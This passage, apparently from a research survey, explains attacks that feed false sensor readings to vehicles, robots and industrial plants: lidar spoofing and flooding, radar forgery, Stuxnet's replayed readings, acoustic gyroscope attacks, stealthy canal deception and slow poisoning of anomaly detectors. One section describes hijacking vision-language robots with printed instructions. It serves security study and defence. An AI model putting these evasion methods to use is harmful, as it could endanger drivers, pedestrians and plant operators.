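More recent tests on commercial sign-reading systems gave mixed results. According to a short summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator, some published attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular product, but the results did not carry over to others. One reason was that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. This should make hiding a sign harder, because the attacker has to hide it from every viewpoint along the approach, but adding a false sign easier,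 because one false detection may be enough.

An attacker can also project an image and then switch it off, leaving nothing behind. In 2020 Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University projected a human figure onto the road in front of a Tesla running its driver-assistance software, and the car slowed down. Other researchers flash the image in short bursts, which makes anomaly-detection software less likely to detect it. Projection works best in the dark because daylight washes the image out.

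Other attacks interfere with the image sensor directly. Many cameras respond to infrared light that people cannot see, and strong light or a laser can distort part of the picture. Many image sensors read their rows one after another, so a flickering laser can put coloured stripes across the frame, and researchers have used this to make software misread a traffic light. Sound can also blur the picture in some cameras, because a tone like the one that disrupts a drone's gyroscope can disturb the motion sensors used to stabilise the image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a patch designed to have no effect until the attacker plays such a tone.

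These methods work less well at close range, because a nearby object fills more of the frame and shows more detail, which makes it harder to distort. Attacks that use beams of light must also keep them on target while the car moves. Drones that use a downward-facing camera to hover in place over the ground are easier to deceive. Projected light gives the camera false features that seem to stay still, which causes the drone to drift, especially indoors or at low altitude.

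### Robots that obey printed text

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text together, to interpret a scene and choose an action. Because these models can read, an attacker can use written words, which are much simpler to make than an optimised patch. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, an early model that matched pictures to words, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP only labelled pictures, but in a robot the same error can change what the machine does.

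In their 2025 paper *CHAI: Command Hijacking against Embodied AI*, Burbano and colleagues placed signs with misleading instructions in view of models that controlled different machines, and used software to search for the most effective wording and appearance. In trials that used simulation and stored images, their attacks succeeded up to 95.5 per cent of the time against a drone system that follows objects, 81.8 per cent against a driving model and 68.1 per cent against a drone choosing where to land in an emergency. They did not test a full-sized car, but they used printed signs to change the decisions of a small robotic car, which is better evidence that the method works with real lighting and angles.

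In one respect, printed text is harder to defend against than a patch. Better training may stop a network from mistaking a sticker for a speed limit, but designers want a robot to be able to follow written instructions. A car, for example, should obey a handwritten sign that says the bridge is out. The robot therefore has to judge whether the person who put up a sign had the authority to do so, and the camera image often contains no evidence of that.

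### How forged pulses add and hide objects

If a lidar's pulse of infrared light returns after time $t$, the object that reflected it is at distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A delay of 100 nanoseconds corresponds to 15 metres. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots.

A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right colour that arrives while its detector is active. An attacker who shines a stronger pulse into it can create a dot where there is nothing, and sending the pulse 10 nanoseconds earlier brings the dot 1.5 metres closer. Enough dots in the right shape look like a car or a wall. If the attacker only records the lidar's pulses and sends them back, the false object can never appear closer than the attacker's equipment. To place it closer, the attacker must fire before a true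 reflection would have returned, and so must know where the lidar is pointing at every instant. This is possible with older models because they scan in a fixed pattern.

An attacker can hide a real object by moving its dots either far away or so close that the lidar discards them. This also depends on a predictable scan. A cruder method is to flood the lidar with rapid pulses, so that the dots in one direction scatter at random and the object loses its shape. An attacker can do this without knowing the scan pattern.

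Newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but it also defeats attacks that rely on a predictable scan, including the usual ways of making a fake object appear nearby. It does not stop flooding. Some also use pulse fingerprinting. They appear to send pulses in pairs, randomly change the gap within each pair, and accept only returns with the matching gap.

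Flooding can still get past a fingerprint by luck. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, estimate the ideal success rate as

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

where $T_\alpha$ is the timing error the lidar tolerates and $T_A$ is the gap between the attacker's pulses. If that gap is three times the tolerance, about a third of the attempts match. A faster stream raises the odds, but it also overheats the attacker's laser, which then becomes too weak to override the true reflection. In bench tests on two fingerprinted models, plain flooding removed at most about 20 per cent of the dots. Sato and colleagues got round this by firing fast only while the lidar swept across the object they wanted to hide, which let the laser cool for the rest of each turn. They then removed at least 96 per cent of the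 dots within a sector 20 degrees wide. When they widened the sector to 60 degrees, the figure for one of the two models fell to 38 per cent.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier researchers had attacked lidars on vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 metres away. Aiming is harder from farther away, because an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. In work presented at the NDSS 2025 security conference, Sato and colleagues used an infrared camera to locate the lidar. A lidar has to emit light to work, so it shows up as a bright spot on the camera, even at distances where the unit is too small for an ordinary camera to recognise.

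The team rented a private road and put their equipment 2 metres from the lane. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres closer to the approaching car than the equipment was. The car had a lidar on its roof, and detection software processed the lidar's readings. The car approached at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The table shows how often the software failed to detect the pedestrian at 60 km/h with two lidars: the Livox Horizon, a newer model that is not among those known to be fingerprinted, and the Hesai AT128, which is fingerprinted.

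| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, under attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, under attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack hid the pedestrian from the Horizon lidar almost completely until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car relying on this lidar alone would probably have braked too late.

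The AT128 did better than its 100 per cent figures at long range suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. A car at 60 km/h takes 0.6 seconds to cover those 10 metres. At ten scans a second, that gives the software about six chances to detect the pedestrian, with perhaps just enough room to stop. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker result mainly to their receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's light and failed to trigger the attack. They expect a more sensitive receiver to improve the attack.

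No driving software controlled the car in these runs, so the team also ran tests with a small development vehicle that had an older lidar and used Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In another test, it was travelling at 15 km/h when the team added a false wall, and it stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they kept people off the road and had a licensed driver in charge of the experimental vehicle. They conclude that the same attack would very likely cause a crash at speed, but they have not shown this in a single test.

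The parts for the attack cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments used to run it cost about $11,000 more, though cheaper ones could replace the most expensive. The attack's inventors point out that flooding leaves a distinctive random scatter in the point cloud, which software could learn to recognise. A car that detected the scatter could at least slow down.

### Moving a vehicle on its own map

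Many vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. The software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it best fits a stored map or earlier clouds, a process called scan matching. Scan matching is hard to disrupt on a street full of buildings, because points in every direction constrain the position estimate. In a long straight tunnel, the walls determine the vehicle's position from side to side, but only an occasional doorway determines how far along the tunnel it is. An attacker who hides the doorway can make the estimate drift along the tunnel.

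Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, turned this idea into a score for finding vulnerable places. They compute

$$H = \sum_i J_i^{\mathsf T} J_i, \qquad I_i = \lvert v_{\min} \cdot v_i \rvert$$

where $J_i$ describes how the mismatch at dot $i$ changes when the estimated position and heading change. The vector $v_{\min}$ is the eigenvector of $H$ with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the whole scan constrains the estimate least. The vector $v_i$ is the direction in which dot $i$ constrains it most. The importance $I_i$ is therefore high for dots like those on the doorway. A place is vulnerable when the important dots lie close together, within the 80 degrees or so that one attacking device can alter.

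In simulation, a flooding device placed by this method caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres for random placement and 0.4 metres for choosing the ten highest-scoring points on the route. The gain came from working out which objects mattered and placing the device to cover them.

The team then attacked a real ground vehicle with an older lidar, and ran three localisation algorithms on its readings.

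| Algorithm | Error from hiding dots | Error from adding dots |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Nagata and colleagues report errors above 4.2 metres for all three algorithms, but this is true only of the hiding attack. Even the smallest error in the table is large, since a car on a local road touches the lane line after drifting about 0.29 metres. In simulation, adding dots usually did more damage than hiding, but on the real vehicle it did less because the equipment could fill only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

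These are errors in the computed position, and they did not cause the vehicle to drive off the road. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the vehicle located itself by lidar alone and the team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which gave the vehicle fewer landmarks to use.

The 2025 paper suggested that adding inertial sensors might protect such a vehicle. The same group tested this in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) by attacking three algorithms, two of which combine lidar with inertial readings. This time they moved the false wall back and forth. Matching software ignores dots that seem to have moved too far between scans, so the wall did the most damage when it moved just less than that limit. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a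 stationary wall.

With a real laser and an older lidar indoors, the success rate was close to 100 per cent. That rate comes from processing the recorded attacks 100 times with different random starting values, so it is weak evidence of how often a fresh attempt would work. The researchers expect their attack to be less effective against newer lidars with random timing or fingerprints. In simulation, directly comparing the lidar's estimate with the inertial one caught 97 per cent of attacks, and 96 per cent of the alarms were genuine. This protected the vehicle much better than blending the two sources.

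### Better detectors, new weaknesses

Most lidar attacks had been tried only on older detection software. *ATLAS*, a benchmark released by Zhang, Panse and colleagues in June 2026, tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. The researchers simulated attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo, the robotaxi company, producing more than 460,000 point clouds. Attacks alternated with clean intervals, each lasting about 3 seconds. Some attacks added a false car made of 100 to 1,000 dots. Others removed most of the dots in a sector around a real car, at rates taken from the NDSS experiments.

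The detectors accepted the false car in 32 to 54 per cent of cases when it had the most dots and stayed at a fixed place on the road. Removal hid the real car in 50 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and the width of the sector. Detectors that score higher on ordinary driving data resisted removal better, but false cars fooled them more often. Zhang, Panse and colleagues think the training method explains this. Developers often paste cars from one recorded scene into another to provide more examples, so a detector may learn to accept a car that does not quite fit its surroundings. Their evidence is indirect. When they gave one detector a memory of which spaces were occupied, it resisted removal better but accepted more false cars in most settings.

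The removal figures probably overstate the danger, because a detection counts only if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least 70 per cent of their combined volume. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box placed 0.8 metres too far forward fails this test, but a vehicle that made this error would still register an object ahead and could brake. Zhang, Panse and colleagues also say the rankings still need checking against real attack hardware.

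The benchmark also shows that some detectors that combine several scans rely mostly on the latest one, so earlier clean scans do little to offset a false one. In one test, a detector that used four scans missed the hidden car about 90 per cent of the time when all four were corrupted, but about 15 per cent of the time when only the newest was clean. An attacker can therefore fool such a detector almost at once, but has to keep hitting the lidar to maintain the effect.

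### Forged radar echoes

Car radar typically sends out a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing signal has reached a higher frequency, and the difference $f_b$ gives the distance. Speed comes from the change in phase $\Delta\varphi$ between one chirp and the next:

$$f_b = \frac{2SR}{c}, \qquad \Delta\varphi = \frac{4\pi v T}{\lambda}$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises, $R$ is the distance, $v$ is the speed towards or away from the radar, $T$ is the time between chirps and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. A forged echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes an object seem 15 metres further away. If the forger also shifts the phase a little more with each chirp, a stationary object seems to move. The forged speed has to match the rate at which the forged distance changes, because software can compare them.

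An attacker can forge a radar echo with little power, because the radar's signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, while the forged echo makes the trip only once. For a car that reflects like a surface of 10 square metres, 50 metres away, a transmitter at the same distance with the radar's own power and antenna would produce a signal about 3,000 times as strong as the true echo. Timing the echo is harder. To make an object appear closer than the transmitter, the attacker has to predict the radar's chirp and send the echo before the chirp arrives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attackers who predict it by observing earlier chirps and estimating their pattern.

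Attackers can also drown out a radar's true echoes to hide an object, or fix patterned material to a surface so that it returns a misleading echo without any transmitter. These attacks matter because radar supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Echoes are harder to forge when the radar varies its chirps unpredictably. Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced the attacks that use a transmitter through to braking or a collision, but they had to assume a vehicle that detects objects by radar alone, so their results are weak evidence about cars that also carry cameras and lidar.

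### From a false reading to a collision

Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace how a fake car in lidar data could make a vehicle brake, and the attack can fail at every stage. A newer lidar may reject the forged pulses. If it accepts them, the detector must still classify the resulting points as a car, and that detection must hold up against camera images of an empty road. Researchers have seldom tested this last step. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, only 4 were tested against a system that combined several sensors.

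The next stage, tracking, links detections from one moment to the next and filters out many brief errors. If an attack has to succeed in six scans in a row, and each scan is independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent success rate per scan will succeed in 53 per cent of attempts, and one with a 50 per cent rate will succeed in fewer than 2 per cent. Hiding an object also requires a sustained attack, because a tracker keeps a recently detected car on record for a while after the detections stop.

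The false car must then make the planner brake. An attacker could place it right in front of the vehicle, but lidar attacks are weakest within about 5 metres, where a real object would produce a dense and detailed cloud of points. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it more practical to create a false car at medium distance and move it so that the prediction software forecasts that it will cut in. The planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Whether this works depends on the software. Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, may make no forecast for an object that moves too slowly, and it relies mainly on lane markings where they are clear.

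Finally, the braking has to cause harm, and on an empty road an unnecessary stop is only a nuisance. Hiding a real object is more dangerous at this stage because the vehicle keeps moving towards it.

Small errors can also grow as later parts of the software process them. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues made the software label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started again, and for a time the system did not predict where the car would go. The survey also leaves out cars in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. These cars have no separate tracker or planner to filter out an error, so the survey's conclusions about where attacks fail may not apply to them.

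### Attacks by people other than researchers

Researchers ran the tests described here with their own or hired equipment, in simulation or on recorded data, so the tests do not show whether anyone has used these methods against a car in service. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed academic papers, which would not normally cover such an attack. Police or a manufacturer could easily mistake an attack for a fault, because driver-assistance systems sometimes brake for no apparent reason even when nobody is attacking them. Sato and colleagues saw no major technical obstacle to using their equipment on public roads, and they warned companies that make automated cars before publishing.

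People have deliberately disabled driverless cars in service by simpler means. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise, and the cars stopped until someone removed the cones. The cones were real objects, not forged readings, and the cars did what a cautious designer would want when something blocks the view. A cone costs a few dollars, so an attacker who only wants to stop a car has little reason to build a laser, though a cone cannot hide a pedestrian from the car.

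## How have the sensors inside factories and machines been falsified?

Evidence of falsified sensor readings in industry comes from attacks on working plants as well as from experiments. The best documented attack is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which antivirus researchers discovered in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs what the malware did from its code and from photographs and video of the plant.

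### How Stuxnet replayed normal readings

The Natanz plant enriched uranium by spinning a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in thousands of centrifuges. Each cascade linked 164 of them in 15 groups called stages. The rotors often broke, so the plant had a protection system. When a centrifuge vibrated badly, valves cut it off from the others and engineers replaced it while the rest kept running. If a stage lost several centrifuges, the gas pressure in the remaining ones rose, which strained their rotors. A pressure sensor on each stage then triggered an exhaust valve to let gas out.

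In 2007, someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning website. That version infected the industrial computers, or controllers, that ran this protection system. Langner reconstructs the attack as follows.

1. The malware placed itself between the controller's electrical connections and the plant's own control program. At first it passed all readings and commands through unchanged.
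2. When a rare combination of process conditions occurred, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds.
3. It then fed the recording to the control program in a loop. The program kept running on these old values, which also reached the alarm software and the screens in the control room.
4. It closed the valves on the first two and last two stages. Gas still flowed into the cascade but could no longer leave, so the pressure rose. The control program's own commands no longer had any effect.
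5. It kept the exhaust valves shut. Separate small controllers operated these valves, so replaying values inside the main controller was not enough. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed their calibration.
6. It monitored the state of the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and ended the attack before they failed all at once.

Calibration is the rule that converts a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. In a simple case the rule is $p = \alpha s + \beta$, where $s$ is the signal and $p$ the pressure. If an attacker sets $\alpha$ to zero and $\beta$ to the normal pressure, every signal converts to the normal pressure, so the exhaust valve stays shut however high the real pressure goes.

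### Concealing the damage

The false calibration made the damage possible, because working exhaust valves would have released the gas. The control program could no longer move the valves, so the recording mainly hid the damage from operators, who might have stopped the process by hand or called in someone to investigate if they had seen the real pressure.

Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually and make the Iranians doubt their own engineering. Wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have exposed the attack, and Iran could have replaced them, since in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in store. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Langner thinks the attackers had to build a working cascade of their own and test it with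 real uranium hexafluoride.

Many accounts attribute the replay to the wrong version of Stuxnet. The version that spread widely and led to the discovery raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. It suspended the normal control program rather than replaying a recording. This left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory, and any monitoring screen would have shown those. The frozen value looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. A frozen pressure reading would have been more suspicious, since pressure varies from moment to moment.

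People in the centrifuge hall could still have heard the speed change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The malware could not falsify this sound because it did not pass through the controller. Recorded sensor readings also do not respond to anything the controller does, so a defender can use secret test signals to detect them.

Stuxnet's code shows what the attackers intended much better than what they achieved. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and treat Stuxnet as a possible cause. The dates fit the rotor-speed version of Stuxnet better than the replay version, so these losses are weak evidence that the replay attack caused any damage.

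Stuxnet is also an imperfect example of deceiving secure software, because the attackers first had to put malicious code on the controller. The pressure sensors produced accurate signals, and the attackers falsified them before they reached the plant's own program. But the attackers left that program running, and it processed the false readings as its designers intended.

### Why many instruments send unauthenticated readings

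In many plants, an attacker can falsify a reading without installing malware on the controller. Older instruments often send a reading as an electric current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the scale to 20 at the top. Anyone who can connect to the wire can produce a current of 12 milliamps, which the controller would read as half scale.

Digital instruments often use Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A basic Modbus message contains a device address, a code for the type of request, and the data, but no signature or password to show who sent it. This was reasonable when the devices shared a cable inside a locked building, but many of these devices are now on wider networks. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024), in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, count more than 46,000 industrial devices that use Modbus and are reachable from the internet.

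Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that MeriTalk reported in February 2026. The agency wrote that without them an attacker can impersonate a device or change a message in transit. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) lists cost, complexity, limited bandwidth and poor compatibility between products among the reasons operators have not switched. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains that operators also fear downtime. Most plants have never suffered a forged reading, but a plant that runs day and night loses money if a security upgrade interrupts it.

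Operators can instead put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate traffic between parts of the network. This is cheaper, but it leaves the connection between the gateway and the instrument unprotected.

### The heating failure in Lviv

Late on 22 January 2024, attackers disrupted a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, in sub-zero temperatures. Graham and his colleagues at Dragos, which sells industrial security, report that the heating company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. They based their account on information from Ukraine's security service. The attackers had broken into the heating company's network through a router, possibly as early as April 2023.

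On this account, the attackers remotely sent Modbus commands directly to the heating controllers, making them report inaccurate measurements. Graham told reporters that the controllers then registered the water as hotter than it was and did not heat it, according to Dark Reading's *Novel ICS Malware Sabotaged Water-Heating Services in Ukraine*.

The attackers also replaced the controllers' built-in software with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company used. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists this loss of view separately from the changed settings that caused the false measurements. Cutting off the operators' view, as the Lviv attackers did, is much easier than showing them reassuring readings, as Stuxnet did, but it alerts the operators that something is wrong.

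SCADASEC disputes much of this. Trout Software's *FrostyGoop malware analysis* summarises its version, in which the attack affected only 324 heating units and the company restored all of them within 13 hours. SCADASEC also doubts that the controllers Dragos names controlled anything, and says they mainly read heat meters. Trout Software's *FrostyGoop malware report* describes SCADASEC's version as based on official Ukrainian sources.

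Both accounts agree that people lost their heating, but they disagree about whether the affected device controlled it. A false reading on a meter that controls nothing would not have left the water cold. Dragos's explanation is detailed and comes from people who had access to the investigators, so it is probably right in outline, but the Lviv case is weaker evidence of deception by false readings than many retellings suggest.

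### Falsified readings in 2025 and 2026

Most recent cases have been cruder. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (2025) describes three in Canada. Attackers tampered with pressure values at a water facility, and the community's service deteriorated. They manipulated a fuel tank gauge at an oil and gas company, which set off false alarms. On a farm, they changed temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo, which could have become dangerous if not caught in time. The alert does not make clear whether the attackers altered the silo's sensor readings or the levels it was set to maintain.

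The evidence is clearer for a series of attacks on US petrol stations. Automatic gauges report how much fuel is in the underground tanks, and some were connected to the internet without a password. In *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*, Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026 that intruders had in some cases changed the displayed readings but not the amount of fuel. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but a gauge falsified to show a steady level could hide a leak. Lyngaas's sources suspected Iran, but CISA and its partner agencies had not attributed the attacks to anyone when they published a fact sheet on 2 June.

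A more serious campaign combined false displays with changes to the control programs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US government bodies and updated on 22 July, describes attacks on water, energy and local government systems. The attackers manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site they kept the program's ordinary functions but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

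As with Stuxnet, the attackers interfered with both the process and the information about it. But they got in through badly configured equipment on the open internet, and the advisory does not describe anything as elaborate as a replayed recording. Hiding such interference no longer seems to require the resources that went into the Natanz attack, at least against a poorly protected plant.

### False readings and false commands

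A false command goes straight to a valve or motor, while a false reading goes to the controller, which uses it to choose a command. Reports of industrial attacks often don't distinguish between the two. The attackers at Natanz used both, shutting valves with false commands and looping false pressure readings. At the petrol stations, the attackers changed only the readings.

The Lviv attack is harder to classify. The attackers sent commands over the network, but according to Dragos, those commands changed how the controllers measured temperature, so the controllers left the water unheated. A safety rule that rejects dangerous commands to a boiler would not have helped, because a command to leave water unheated is not dangerous.

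In all these incidents the attackers used a network or altered a program, which can leave traces in logs and memory for investigators to find. An attacker who disturbs the sensing element itself may leave no such traces.

### Sound that registers as motion

Drones and phones measure their own motion with microscopic moving parts etched into chips. In a typical gyroscope, the chip keeps a tiny mass vibrating. When the device turns, the mass also gets pushed sideways with a force

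$$F = 2mv\Omega$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ is the speed of its vibration and $\Omega$ is the rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways movement and calculates $\Omega$ from it. Sound can push the mass sideways too. The effect is usually negligible, but at the resonant frequency each push adds to the last, as with a child on a swing, and the chip registers a rotation that is not happening.

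One might expect the effect to average out, because the sound pushes the mass back and forth thousands of times a second. But the chip takes its readings at fixed intervals. A vibration of frequency $f$, sampled $f_s$ times a second, appears in the readings at the frequency

$$f_a = \lvert f - n f_s \rvert$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes $f_a$ smallest. If a gyroscope takes 1,000 readings a second, a 20,000 Hz tone gives $f_a = 0$. Each reading catches the vibration at the same point, so the false rotation looks steady. If the chip's clock runs 0.01 per cent fast, $f_a$ becomes 2 Hz and the false rotation swings back and forth twice a second. An attacker who wants to steer a device has to correct for this drift, while one who only wants to crash it does not.

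Son and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested 15 models of gyroscope in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015). Using an ordinary loudspeaker, they found resonant frequencies below 30,000 Hz in seven of the models. They then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, and the other did not crash. Distance makes the attack much harder, because sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles. If a speaker 10 centimetres away is just loud enough, one 10 metres away has to be 40 decibels louder.

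Accelerometers have a similar weakness. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues tested 20 models from five manufacturers. They could push the output of 15 to a false value, and had fuller control over 13. They added false steps to a Fitbit exercise tracker with a five-dollar speaker. They also tested a toy car that users steer through an app by tilting their phone. Playing a sound file through the phone's own speaker disturbed its accelerometer and steered the car. An attacker needs no equipment near the victim for this, only a way to get the phone to play the file.

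Trippel and colleagues traced the weakness to the circuit's amplifiers and filters. Some amplifiers distorted the strong vibration into a steady false signal, and some filters let through high frequencies that should have been removed before sampling. Better amplifiers and filters would fix both problems, but owners can't easily replace a chip already soldered into a device. The researchers therefore also proposed taking readings at slightly random times, which stops the tone from lining up with them. A US government alert in March 2017 warned users of the affected chips.

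The weakness was still present in 2018, when Tu and colleagues adjusted the sound continuously to counter the clock drift and gained some control over 17 of the 25 devices they tested. In *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023), Jeong and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the true motion from disturbed gyroscope readings without changing the hardware. The device counts all come from chips designed before 2019, so they do not show what share of chips now on sale has the same fault.

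### Radio interference and an incubator

Radio waves can change a reading without moving or heating anything. A common type of temperature probe, the thermocouple, produces only about 40 millionths of a volt per degree, so the instrument has to amplify its signal. The wires to the probe also act as an antenna. An ideal amplifier would turn a radio signal into a rapid vibration that averages to zero and is easy to filter out. A real one is slightly nonlinear. If its output is $g_1 v + g_2 v^2$ and the radio signal is $v = A\sin\omega t$, the average output is

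$$\frac{g_2 A^2}{2}$$

The error is a steady voltage like the one a real change in temperature would produce, so a filter placed after the amplifier can't separate the two. Doubling the amplitude of the radio signal at the amplifier quadruples the error. If the probe produces 40 millionths of a volt per degree, an error equivalent to 100 millionths of a volt at the probe shifts the reading by 2.5 degrees.

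In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu and colleagues changed an infant incubator's temperature reading from a distance, which could make its controller heat or cool the air wrongly. The temperature alarms did not go off because they relied on the falsified measurements. The researchers found that the usual protections were not sufficient and built a prototype detector for the interference. The experiment used real medical equipment but no patients, and in a hospital, a nurse might notice that a baby was too warm.

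Unlike Stuxnet, these attacks do not depend on malicious code or an insecure network, so they are the clearest cases of feeding false readings to a machine whose software is sound. But they were demonstrated in short-range experiments, and the attacker has to know which chip or amplifier the target contains.

### Hiding a change from the detectors

An industrial plant may have software that checks for impossible readings, so a harmful false value must also be plausible to go unnoticed. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design run a small working water-treatment plant to study such attacks. For a dataset published in 2016, Goh and colleagues recorded seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. In one attack, they raised a tank's reported level by 1 millimetre a second. They wanted the controller to stop filling the tank while a pump kept emptying it,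 until the pump ran dry. A rule that flags sudden jumps would miss such a slow change.

A better detector would compare the level with the flow. If water enters at rate $q_{\text{in}}$ and leaves at rate $q_{\text{out}}$, a tank with surface area $S$ should change its level over a time $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta h = \frac{(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{S}$$

The gap between the reported level and this prediction is the residual. In the Singapore attack, the reported level would rise even when the measured flows meant it should fall, so the residual would grow. To defeat this check, an attacker has to calculate how the interference changes the level and subtract exactly that change from the reading.

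In *Stealthy Deception Attacks on Water SCADA Systems* (2010), Amin and colleagues falsified water-level readings on a real irrigation canal at Gignac in southern France. Automated gates divide the canal into pools, and a controller opens and closes them to keep the water at a set level. Stealing water from a pool lowers its level, which a sensor would normally detect. To hide the drop, the attacker adds the same amount to the sensor's reading. The reported level is then what it would have been without the theft, so it stays close to the expected level and the controller does not send more water to make up the loss. The researchers report that they took water unnoticed until they ended the attack.

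The researchers assumed a strong attacker who knew how water moved through the canal, how the detector worked and what the sensors were reporting. A thief with a poor model of the canal would add slightly too much or too little to the readings, and the errors could build up until the detector noticed. He would also have to falsify every sensor reading the theft affected, and a farmer downstream could still expose the theft by measuring the water level by hand.

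## Can an attacker corrupt what a system learns from its sensors?

The researchers who took water from the Gignac canal had to send false readings that the detector would treat as normal. If a detector keeps learning from the readings it receives, an attacker can instead change what it treats as normal. This is called poisoning, and unlike spoofing, it continues to have an effect after the attacker stops sending false readings.

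Operators have good reason to let a detector keep learning, because pumps wear out, seasons change and engineers replace parts, all of which gradually change what normal readings look like. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a detector that became useless on later recordings from the same test plant until its developers retrained it. A natural precaution is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. An attacker can still corrupt the detector under this rule, but has to do it slowly.

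### How a moving baseline can hide an overheating pump

Suppose a detector monitors a pump bearing that normally runs at 60 °C. It raises an alarm if a reading is more than 10 degrees from its baseline, and each day it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards that day's reading:

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \lambda\,(y_k - b_k), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Here $b_k$ is the baseline on day $k$ and $y_k$ is the reading. An attacker who controls the sensor reports a temperature 9 degrees above the baseline every day. No reading raises an alarm, and the baseline rises by 0.9 degrees a day. After 34 days the baseline is 90.6 °C. The attacker then stops falsifying the readings and makes the pump overheat. The sensor accurately reports 100 °C, and the detector classifies this as normal.

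In general, shifting the baseline by $D$ takes about $D/(\lambda s)$ updates, where $s$ is how far each false reading is from the baseline. The attacker in this example also has to keep supplying false readings once he has started, because from the twelfth day on, an accurate reading of 60 °C would be more than 10 degrees below the baseline and would set off the alarm. An attacker can avoid this problem if the system uses a neural network, because the network can learn to accept both the old pattern and the new one.

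### Poisoning experiments on plant detectors

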